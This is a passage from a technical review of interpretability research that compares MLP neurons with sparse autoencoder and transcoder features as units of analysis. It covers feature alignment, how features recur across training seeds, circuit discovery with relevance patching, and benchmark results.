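If many transcoder features are close to neurons, the neurons alone might be able to replace a transcoder. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski sparsified the MLP layers by keeping the k neurons with the largest absolute values on each token (k = 32, 64 or 128) and setting the others to zero. They fixed the number of neurons rather than a cutoff because typical values can differ tenfold between a model's early and late layers.

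The researchers compared the sparsified neurons with public transcoders on squared error in the layer's output, as a fraction of its variance, and on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift when the sparse version replaces the original layers. Sparsified neurons did badly on both at first. In Gemma 3 4B, their squared error was larger than the output's variance, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. This was probably because the model normalises the MLP's output, which makes its scale matter. After the researchers trained one linear map per layer to correct the sparsified output, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the squared error stayed substantially higher.

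They conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, the comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the loss used to train the linear maps included the KL divergence itself, and the paper describes no similar tuning of the transcoders.

Neurons also did well at classification. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a language or a headline, the researchers picked the single unit that best separated the two classes. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random positive example activates it more than a random negative one. In Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for transcoder features. Neurons were better on 70 tasks and transcoder features on 18, with 25 ties. Neurons had the higher average for all nine pairs of model and dictionary, although transcoders were still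 much better at providing a dedicated unit for a two-word phrase.

### How common neuron-aligned features are

Shabalin and Piotrowski then counted neuron-aligned features, which they call neuron features, in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In most of them, aligned features form a distinct cluster with high similarity on both sides, so the count does not depend entirely on the choice of threshold. The table shows some of their results with a threshold of 0.7. The first two columns of figures are averages over the second half of each model's layers, and the last is for the first half.

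| Model | Share of dictionary, late layers | Share of active features, late layers | Share of active features, early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 48% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 53% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 43% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 55% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 55% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 34% | 24% |

The paper's main finding is that these features account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the table, this holds for seven of the 13 transcoders, and the lowest share is 14%. The claim is better supported by the results for a threshold of 0.6 at a single layer two thirds of the way through each model, where the share rises from 57.9% in Gemma 3 1B to 82.8% in Gemma 3 27B.

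The share of features that match a single neuron depends heavily on the dictionary's size. The Gemma transcoders all have 262,144 features per layer, but larger models have more neurons to match, so the share rises with model size. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share was almost inversely proportional to the number of features. The share of neurons with a matching feature is more informative. With 32,000 features, 78% of the layer's neurons had a feature whose decoder matched their output direction at 0.7 or above. This rose to 93% with 256,000 features and did not increase further with a million.

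Some neurons have several matching features. The layer tested in Gemma 3 27B has about 97,000 aligned features at a threshold of 0.6, but only 43,008 neuron directions, even counting each neuron twice, once for each sign.

Aligned features fire more than ten times as often as other features on average, so they make up a larger share of the activity than of the dictionary. They are still more selective than the neurons they match. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical aligned feature fired about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the 32 strongest in the layer.

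For a feature to behave like a neuron, both its encoder and its decoder have to match the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 301 feature-neuron pairs in Gemma 3 4B with a decoder similarity of at least 0.8 and varying encoder similarity. They tested how well the neuron's value predicted whether the feature was active. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher when encoder similarity was above 0.7, but only about 0.66 when it was between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Only 15 pairs fell in that lower range, but the result suggests some caution about counts that use the 0.6 threshold.

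### What the other features add

If the remaining features also described the layer's computation, they should help predict how its output responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses for a given input. Each active transcoder feature contributes the product of its decoder column and its encoder row to the transcoder's Jacobian, and each neuron contributes a similar product to the MLP's. The cosine similarity between a feature's contribution and a neuron's equals the similarity of their input weights times the similarity of their output weights, so a feature that matches a neuron at 0.7 on both sides matches its contribution at 0.49.

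At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was the same using only the aligned features, and about 0.05 using only the others. Across the late layers of the Gemma models, sparsified neurons with the same number of active units scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

Aligned features could be expected to do well here, because the test favours features that resemble the neurons' own contributions. The more informative result is that the other features add almost nothing. But Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only very small changes in the input, so a feature that summarises the joint behaviour of many neurons could still predict what happens after a larger change.

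Some of the other features also seem to combine a few neurons in a useful way. One transcoder feature at layer 22 fires on the word "red". No neuron in its combination is so specific. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". The feature's decoder is roughly

0.49 × ("red" or "transparent") + 0.40 × (colours) + 0.21 × ("red" or "ted") + 0.18 × ("rid" or "rig")

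where each label stands for that neuron's output direction. This combination has a similarity of 0.78 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.58 for the first neuron alone. The feature fails the test for alignment, but it appears to separate a meaning that the neurons mix with others. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model itself represents such features.

### An SAE on the layer's output

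Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the MLP output of the same layer to check whether SAEs also learn neuron-aligned features. Each SAE has 262,144 features, with 64 active on each token. They counted a feature as aligned if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.5 with the same neuron's output direction, ignoring sign. By this looser standard, 4.39% of features were aligned, and they accounted for 19.2% of the activity.

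In Nanda's 2023 census, 3.9% of features belonged to the one-neuron class. The first figure is similar only by coincidence, because the two percentages measure different things.

Nanda's count concerns how a column's squared weight is distributed among neurons, whose axes are perpendicular, but the output directions of 10,240 neurons can't all be perpendicular in a 2,560-dimensional space. Suppose a column has equal weight on two neurons whose output directions are 60 degrees apart. Nanda's rule would not put this column in the one-neuron class, since the second neuron has half the squared weight. But the column's effect on the output is 30 degrees from each neuron's output direction, a cosine similarity of 0.87, so in the output space it would look like a match for both neurons.

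Nanda's cutoff is also stricter. His threshold of 35% of the squared weight corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.59 with the neuron's axis, compared with 0.5 in the newer test. But he looked only at the decoder, while the newer test also requires the encoder to match.

His percentage excludes the ultra-rare features. His roughly 260 one-neuron features were 1.6% of the whole dictionary and could match at most 13% of the layer's neurons. The newer SAE has about 11,500 aligned features, more than the layer has neurons.

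### Features that recur across seeds

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs to see which features would appear in both. The runs differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. It is hard to argue that a feature is a fixed part of the model if it depends on the seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most features in one SAE don't reappear in another trained on the same data. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the features of two SAEs one to one, maximising the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared,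 and for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training.

Recurrence was much rarer overall in Shabalin and Piotrowski's SAEs, but it was common among aligned features. They counted a feature as recurring if the other SAE had a feature with encoder and decoder similarities to it above 0.7. The table shows approximate counts calculated from their percentages.

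| | Features | Recurring | Share that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron-aligned | 11,500 | 9,600 | 83.4% |
| Other | 250,600 | 3,000 | 1.20% |
| All | 262,144 | 12,600 | 4.81% |

About three quarters of the recurring features are neuron-aligned, compared with fewer than one in 20 features in the dictionary as a whole. The pattern was similar in TopK transcoders for the same layer, but it weakened as the dictionary grew.

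| Features in the transcoder | Recurring | Neuron-aligned | Both | Aligned share of recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

The pattern did not hold for JumpReLU transcoders. Those with 262,000 features had about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 aligned ones, so at least four fifths of the recurring features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these unmatched features, which are the main evidence against their broader suggestion that neurons may be the only consistent structure transcoders find.

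Recurrence across two runs shows that a feature does not depend on the random starting weights, but not that the model uses the feature as a unit. The runs share their data, loss and architecture, and a bias in any of these will appear in both. For example, the shared encoder direction of Nanda's ultra-rare features appeared in two separately trained SAEs, but the features he examined were not interpretable.

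A feature that doesn't recur across SAEs may still represent something real. In the Pythia SAEs, one feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automated test gave its description a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Features found in more of the SAEs tended to have better descriptions, but recurrence and interpretability still need to be measured separately.

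Two runs can also describe the same structure in different ways. Suppose the activations trace a circle, and each SAE covers it with three features 120 degrees apart. If one set is rotated 60 degrees from the other, each feature's closest counterpart has a similarity of 0.5. No feature would count as recurring, although both SAEs cover the same circle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports this possibility. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features cluster in subspaces that do recur, but that they contribute little to the reconstruction or to predictions.

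Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs will learn the same features if they have the same objective and enough data, training gets close to the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The circle violates the last condition. It is also doubtful that SAE training in general gets close to the best solution, because the loss has many local minima where training can stop.

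Features can look less stable than they would be after more training. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run, but only 2% of features closely matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their TopK transcoders on about 490 million tokens. After training, the encoders of the non-aligned features still had a median similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of the aligned features had lost almost all resemblance to theirs. Two features that stay close to different random vectors can't match each other, regardless of what the model computes.

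Firing frequency may also explain part of the gap. The median aligned feature in the SAEs fired 14 times as often as the median non-aligned feature, so the SAEs had far more examples to learn it from. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features recurred in every SAE and the rarest in none, although many features that did not recur were fairly common. Comparing aligned and non-aligned features that fire equally often would show how much of the gap between 83.4% and 1.20% is due to alignment itself.

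### A test with known directions

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, so neither alignment nor recurrence can establish that a dictionary is correct. *Sparse Transformer* addresses this with a model whose MLP output has a known decomposition. The model has five layers, a residual stream 256 numbers wide and 8,192 neurons per MLP layer. On each token, each MLP layer keeps its eight largest neuron values and sets the others to zero, so its output is exactly a sum of at most eight neuron output directions, each scaled by the neuron's value.

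The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active per token, to match the layer. For each neuron, they took the highest cosine similarity between its output direction and any decoder column, then averaged these values over all neurons. A perfect dictionary would score 1, and one of random directions would score about 0.24. They repeated the test with other numbers of active features and with two other training methods: BatchTopK, which chooses the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to work by themselves. The table gives averages over three seeds.

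| Training setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

In the main experiment, the transcoder's score was 52.6% higher than the SAE's. Its reconstruction error was about 1% of the output's size, compared with 3.8% for the SAE. The transcoder scored 0.564 on recovering the neurons' input directions, which was lower than its score for their output directions. An SAE trained on the layer's output has no counterpart to the input directions.

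*Sparse Transformer* attributes the difference to the training objectives. An SAE can use any set of directions that reconstructs the output well, while a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's computation. The paper stresses that the correct decoder was available to the SAE, and that the SAE's task was easier in one respect because it receives the output it has to reconstruct.

Even with the right decoder, the SAE must infer which neurons were active from the layer's output alone. If the output directions were random, two of them would typically have a similarity of about 1/16. With eight neurons active at strength 1, the direction of an inactive neuron would typically receive a false signal of about √8/16 ≈ 0.18, and the largest of more than 8,000 such signals would be about 0.67. A neuron active at strength 0.5 would often rank below that and be missed. A transcoder can avoid this problem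 by using the layer's input directions, which identify the active neurons exactly. Part of the SAE's disadvantage may therefore come from its simple encoder.

The transcoder's score is also well short of 1, although an exact solution existed when eight features were active. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained a new gated MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. Even with the same architecture and width, the new MLP matched only 72.6% of the original's neurons at a threshold of 0.7. Halving the width once, twice and three times reduced this to 28.2%, 6.3% and 0.9%. Training on the output error alone can evidently miss many of the original neurons, even when copying all of them would be the best solution.

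An imitation can reproduce a neuron's function without having a neuron that matches it. One neuron in the Gemma layer fires on opening brackets in asides. In the imitation with a quarter of the original width, no neuron had a similarity above 0.256 with it, but several punctuation neurons together pushed the output in its direction at the right times. At that width, about 7% of the original neurons were represented without a match, and 9% were both represented and matched.

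*Sparse Transformer* also shows how known features spread across a layer with too few neurons. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the layer with 8,192. For each original neuron, they measured the average activity of the new neurons while the original was active. About 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. For each new neuron, about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of the corresponding total. If we treat the original neurons as features, this resembles a dictionary with fairly short columns and long rows. One new neuron responded to a mixture that included body parts and expressions of time. These averages include activity due to shared context, so they may overstate how many neurons each feature needs.

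The model was trained only on simple children's stories, and the researchers built it so that its individual neurons are the correct features to find. An ordinary language model may compute with combinations of neurons, in which case a transcoder whose features closely matched individual neurons would miss part of the computation.

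## Explaining a behaviour with neurons or with features

To find out whether neurons or features better explain what a model does, researchers pick a behaviour and look for the smallest set of neurons, or of features, that accounts for it. They call this set, together with the connections between its units, a circuit. The number of features that match neurons does not show which unit explains behaviour better.

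### How researchers find a circuit

The standard test behaviour is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a language model should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should prefer "has". For a sentence x, let the margin m be the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

The most direct way to score a unit is to run the model on x, replace the unit's activation with the value it has on the altered sentence x′, and see how far the margin falls. This takes a separate run for every unit. The small model Pythia 1B has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, so it would need 131,072 runs per token. Researchers therefore estimate all the scores at once from a gradient:

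score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) and v(x′) are the unit's activations on the two sentences, and ∂m/∂v is the rate at which the margin changes with the activation. Estimates based on this rate are accurate only for small changes in activation, and the two activations may be far apart. A more accurate method, integrated gradients, averages the rate over several points between them.

The researchers then keep the k units with the highest scores and ablate the rest, usually by fixing each one at its average over the dataset. Let m(C) be the average margin when only the circuit C is left intact, m(M) the margin of the whole model, m(∅) the margin with every unit ablated, and m(M∖C) the margin with only the circuit ablated. Two ratios measure the circuit's quality:

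faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing the circuit should eliminate the behaviour. If the margin is 4 for the whole model, 3.2 for the circuit alone, 0.6 for the model without the circuit and 0 for the fully ablated model, then faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.15.

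A circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If two groups of neurons can each produce the whole behaviour, either group alone has a faithfulness of 1, but removing it changes nothing, so its completeness is also 1. If both groups are needed, removing either one destroys the behaviour, but neither can produce it alone.

### The 2024 case for features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared features with neurons in Pythia 70M, using four kinds of agreement sentence that later work adopted as a benchmark. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of each layer, and scored the features with integrated gradients. Fewer than 100 feature nodes preserved most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to preserve half. They could eliminate the behaviour by removing a few feature nodes,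 but had to remove hundreds of neurons to do the same.

Some of those nodes were not features, because Marks and colleagues let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error at a given place as a single node. An error node contains as many numbers as the whole activation vector, so counting it as one unit makes the feature circuits look better than they should. The researchers pointed this out and repeated the test without error nodes. Leaving out the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while leaving out only the MLP and attention errors did less damage.

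The neuron side of the comparison had a more basic problem. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, and they took their 1,500 neurons from the same vectors on which they had trained the SAEs. These neurons were therefore coordinates of the residual stream and of the layers' outputs, not hidden units of an MLP.

### Using the neurons themselves

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with real MLP neurons. They used Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs for its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. For each kind of sentence, they scored units on 300 pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others. They counted the same unit at two tokens as two nodes.

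One comparison kept integrated gradients as the scoring method and changed only the units, from the coordinates of the MLP's output to the neuron activations that the layer multiplies by its output matrix. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

The output matrix makes such a difference plausible. Suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject is plural. Its output direction will usually have some weight on most of the 4,096 coordinates of the layer's output, so a circuit built from those coordinates needs thousands of them to preserve that neuron's contribution. Arora and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the neurons' privileged basis. They also found that neuron scores had more extreme outliers than output coordinates, so fewer neurons added up to the same total. The top-scoring neurons were spread through the model's depth,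 whereas the top-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

With this change, neurons came much closer to SAE features but still needed somewhat larger circuits.

### Relevance patching

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a different scoring method, relevance patching (RelP). Ordinary gradients can mislead when a unit's effect passes through a nonlinearity. For example, Llama's MLPs use SiLU(z) = z·s(z), where s(z) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At its minimum, z = −1.28, this function has a value of −0.28 but a slope of zero, so the gradient assigns zero to any effect on the margin that passes through this point. RelP avoids this by replacing each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current sentence.

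1. Run the model normally and record every SiLU multiplier s(z), every attention weight, and the number by which each normalisation divides its input.
2. Treat all of these as constants when computing gradients. At z = −1.28 the multiplier is 0.22, so SiLU becomes multiplication by 0.22, which still gives −0.28.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two varying numbers, as a gated MLP does.
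4. Compute ∂m/∂v for all neurons in a single backward pass, multiply by v(x) − v(x′), average over the sentence pairs and rank the neurons.

The halving prevents double counting. If a gated neuron multiplies g = 2 by u = 3, the result is 6. The gradient is 3 with respect to g and 2 with respect to u, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2·3 + 3·2 = 12. Half of that is 6, the correct total. Without the halving, a path's score would double each time it passed through a gated MLP.

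The linear version is used only for scoring, and Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons, out of almost 460,000 at each token, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Neuron circuits were then as faithful as SAE circuits of the same size. RelP also improved circuits made from MLP-output SAEs, but only slightly and by less than it improved neuron circuits. Most of the change since 2024 therefore comes from measuring the right units, and a smaller part from scoring them better.

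In Gemma 2 2B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and they came close to the SAE features. The advantage over output coordinates also held when the scoring used no altered sentences, which matters because ordinary text doesn't come in matched pairs. The SAEs in all these comparisons covered layer outputs and the residual stream, so their dictionaries have no neuron rows.

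### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits are understandable as well as small by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had traced how another model answered the same kind of question, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers.

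After excluding 12 neurons that were active on every dataset, RelP found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total of the top five logits. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found.

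They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the answer changed as the label predicted. It did for every group except "state", which left the top answer unchanged. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. That neuron's description is the word "is" when referring to state capitals.

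The evidence is strongest for that single neuron, because the researchers tested it on all the questions. For the six groups, they show one question per group, with one multiplier chosen from the range −4 to 4. They also selected the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, which leaves 234 neurons in the circuit without a described role.

### Dense columns and small circuits

A few hundred neurons can account for a behaviour even if 92% of the features in Nanda's dictionary are neuron-dense. A column lists a feature's weight on every neuron, whatever the neuron then does, while a circuit is found by ranking neurons by their effect on one particular margin. Neurons with small weights can drop out of that ranking even if together they make up most of the column's squared weight.

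In this invented example, a layer has 1,000 neurons, and one feature has an activation of 10 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one.

| | 20 neurons | Other 980 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight in the column | 0.10 | 0.029 |
| Share of squared weight | 20% | 80% |
| Shift in each neuron's value | 1.0 | 0.29 |
| Effect on the margin per unit of shift | 0.15 | 0.02, random sign |
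| Effect of each neuron on the margin | 0.15 | 0.006, random sign |
| Typical size of the combined effect | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The top ten neurons have only 10% of the squared weight, so the feature is dense by Nanda's rule. But a circuit of 20 neurons captures nearly all of the feature's effect on the margin, because the small effects of the other neurons mostly cancel out.

This assumes that the small effects cancel. If all 980 had the same sign, they would add up to 5.6, more than the 3.0 from the large effects, and no small circuit would be faithful. Neuron-dense columns are compatible with both small and large circuits, and only an experiment can show which a model has. Arora and colleagues' result suggests that for subject-verb agreement, the many weak effects either cancel or add up to little.

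Mean ablation also helps to keep circuits small. The sentences in a dataset share a template, so fixing a neuron at its average preserves what they have in common, such as being in English and having a noun in second place. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. Many small weights in a column may reflect this shared context, and an ablated neuron still provides its average contribution. Setting ablated neurons to zero would remove that contribution. Arora and colleagues used zero ablation when scoring without matched pairs, and neurons still gave the smallest circuits.

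A neuron can belong to a small circuit and still be polysemantic, because its score for agreement sentences doesn't depend on what it does on recipes or computer code.

### Tests by other groups

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to find agreement neurons in Pythia 1B and found an even smaller circuit, in which eighteen neurons and one attention head form the main route by which information about the subject reaches the verb. They found the circuit using sentences like "The key to the cabinet", and it also worked on other sentence types and on examples from Wikipedia.

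Their measures are different from faithfulness and completeness, so 18 is not directly comparable with 200. Let G(x) be the log probability of the verb that is right for x minus that of the verb that is right for x′. Then

necessity = (G(x) − G with C at its average) / G(x)

sufficiency = (G(x) − G with C taken from x′) / (G(x) − G(x′))

Both measures leave the rest of the model running normally, whereas measuring faithfulness requires ablating everything outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues required only 50% on each measure for their main count of neurons. If G(x) is 3 and G(x′) is −3, a sufficiency of 50% means swapping the circuit's activations brings G to 0, so the model favours neither verb.

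The model had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000 in training, but the neurons responsible continued to change. Reaching 50% on both measures took 42 neurons at the subject's position at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 20 of them were among the later 41. The circuits have a stable core, although the number of neurons varies considerably.

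The core may be partly due to the uniform sentences. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks that were more varied, including addition and school science questions, in five models. They found a separate circuit, made up of the top 10% of neurons, for each of 1,000 examples per task, rather than averaging scores over a dataset first. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples made up a median of 4.5% of a typical circuit with RelP and 3.9% with a form of integrated gradients. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the medians were 78% and 89%.

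A reuse of 4% is low but above chance, since almost no neuron would appear in half of the circuits if each example picked its 10% at random. Removing the recurring neurons usually reduced accuracy much more than removing random neurons, and it damaged their own task far more than the other tasks. The circuits contain 23,000 neurons or more, so they must include many with tiny effects whose ranking is unstable. Circuit size doesn't fully explain the low reuse, though, because reuse stayed far below that of the larger components even when the researchers kept only the top 1%.

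The choice of scoring method may be a bigger concern when reading a neuron circuit. For the same task, the shared neurons found by the two methods overlapped by only 0.16, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. If the sets were equally large, about 28% of each would be in the other. Two circuits can therefore both affect the behaviour but lead a reader to different conclusions about which neurons produce it. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that feature circuits do not solve these problems.

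Another benchmark tests whether units correspond to a specific variable in a computation. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) start with a simple algorithm a model might be using. In two-digit addition, for example, one variable records whether to carry a 1. They run the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, but give the chosen units the values they have on 30 + 47, which doesn't. If those units represent the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

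The table shows scores averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For the coordinates and the SAE features, the method learns which units to swap. The learned directions come from distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesised algorithm to find the best directions for each variable.

| Variable | Learned directions | Coordinates | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a science question | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
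| Position of that answer in the list | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |

SAE features had a lower average score than coordinates in all 16 comparisons across Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. When each method was judged by its best single layer, SAE features were ahead in three comparisons, by one point each. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, but their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream. The result is evidence against using SAEs to isolate known variables, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons would do better. The learned directions usually scored highest, which suggests that combinations of coordinates are useful even if SAEs don't find the best ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later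 entries to the benchmark improved substantially by using nonlinear functions of the activations.

In the same benchmark's test of circuits made from attention heads and whole MLP layers, RelP did no better on Llama 3.1 8B than the plain gradient method with matched sentences. Arora and colleagues scored each method by the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, and both averaged 0.08 over five tasks. RelP's advantage may therefore be mainly in scoring small units such as neurons.

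### Where features still have an advantage

Neuron circuits are weaker in how well people can understand them, which counting units does not measure. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The automatic descriptions of neurons also often miss what a neuron does in the task. In an addition circuit, one neuron affects the answer mostly when the sum ends in 7, but its description concerns the format of years in discussions of US presidents. One of the "say Austin" neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'". In the agreement circuit, the top-scoring neuron at the subject's position responds negatively to English plural subjects, but the description of its negative side is "direct references to objects or concepts".

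A label based on general text is more useful if it still applies when the unit takes part in a new task. Marks and colleagues tested this for features with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers read examples of each from general text and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. An accuracy of 50% on gender would mean its answers no longer depended on gender.

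| Units removed | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features, chosen by reading them | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features, chosen by their measured effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons, chosen by their measured effect on gender | 75.5% | 73.2% |

Choosing features by reading them worked as well as measuring their effects with labelled data, so the labels carried over to the new task. The researchers gave up on choosing neurons by reading them because almost none were interpretable. However, these neurons were coordinates of layer outputs and the residual stream, as in their agreement test. Repeating SHIFT with MLP neurons would be a fairer test. It would also be useful because SHIFT depends on what the labels mean as well as on how many units a circuit needs.

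Small feature circuits can be incomplete too. Marks and colleagues cut an agreement circuit down to 86 nodes so that they could annotate it by hand, but this left it with a faithfulness of only 0.21. The circuit had an understandable structure, with features that detect the subject's number, detect the start of an intervening clause, or promote a singular or plural verb. But most of the model's performance depended on nodes outside it.

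Features can also represent things that no single neuron does. The clearest examples are the two-word phrases that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. Transcoders usually had a dedicated feature for such a phrase, but there was almost never a dedicated neuron. If a behaviour depends on one of these phrases, a feature circuit could show the phrase as one node. A neuron circuit would have to represent it with several neurons, each of which also responds to other things, and a reader would have to work out which combination matters.

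How much the choice of unit matters also depends on the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced circuits with several transcoders. In the last third of the layers, neuron-aligned features made up about 38% of the nodes for one transcoder and at least 40% for the others. A feature circuit and a neuron circuit will therefore share many units in those layers. In early layers the share of neuron-aligned features was at most a third, and it fell further when they kept only the most influential nodes.

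They also compared circuits by replacement score, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that passes through the chosen units rather than through unexplained error. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's public Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. In that range, some transcoders therefore leave less of the computation unexplained than the same number of neurons, although how much less depends on their training.

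## Methods that make feature-neuron links sparse

A dictionary with few nonzero weights would be easier to read by column and by row. One way to get such a dictionary is to limit how many neurons each SAE feature may use, which makes reconstruction worse or requires more active features. Another is to factorise the neuron values into small groups of neurons, which researchers have tried with only a few hundred features. A third is to train the language model itself with mostly zero weights, which takes far more computing power.

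### Penalising the dictionary

The usual SAE loss charges nothing for spreading a column over many neurons. A second L1 penalty changes that:

loss = ‖x − b − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁ + μ Σ_i ‖D_i‖₁

Here D_i is feature i's column, ‖D_i‖₁ is the sum of its absolute weights, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Since every column has length 1, this sum is 1 for a column with all its weight on one neuron and √n for one spread evenly over n neurons, or about 45 when n is 2,048. The sum changes when we rotate the neuron space, so this loss, unlike the usual one, favours the neuron directions. A penalty on the squared weights would have no effect, because the squares in each column always add up to 1.

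The alternative is a hard limit of s nonzero weights per column. After each training step, we keep the s largest weights in each column, set the others to zero and rescale the column to length 1.

To see the drawback, suppose a layer has two neurons and a single diagonal feature. When the feature is active with strength 1, it raises each neuron's activation by 0.71. The table compares three dictionaries for this feature.

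| Columns | Squared error | Sum of activations | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |

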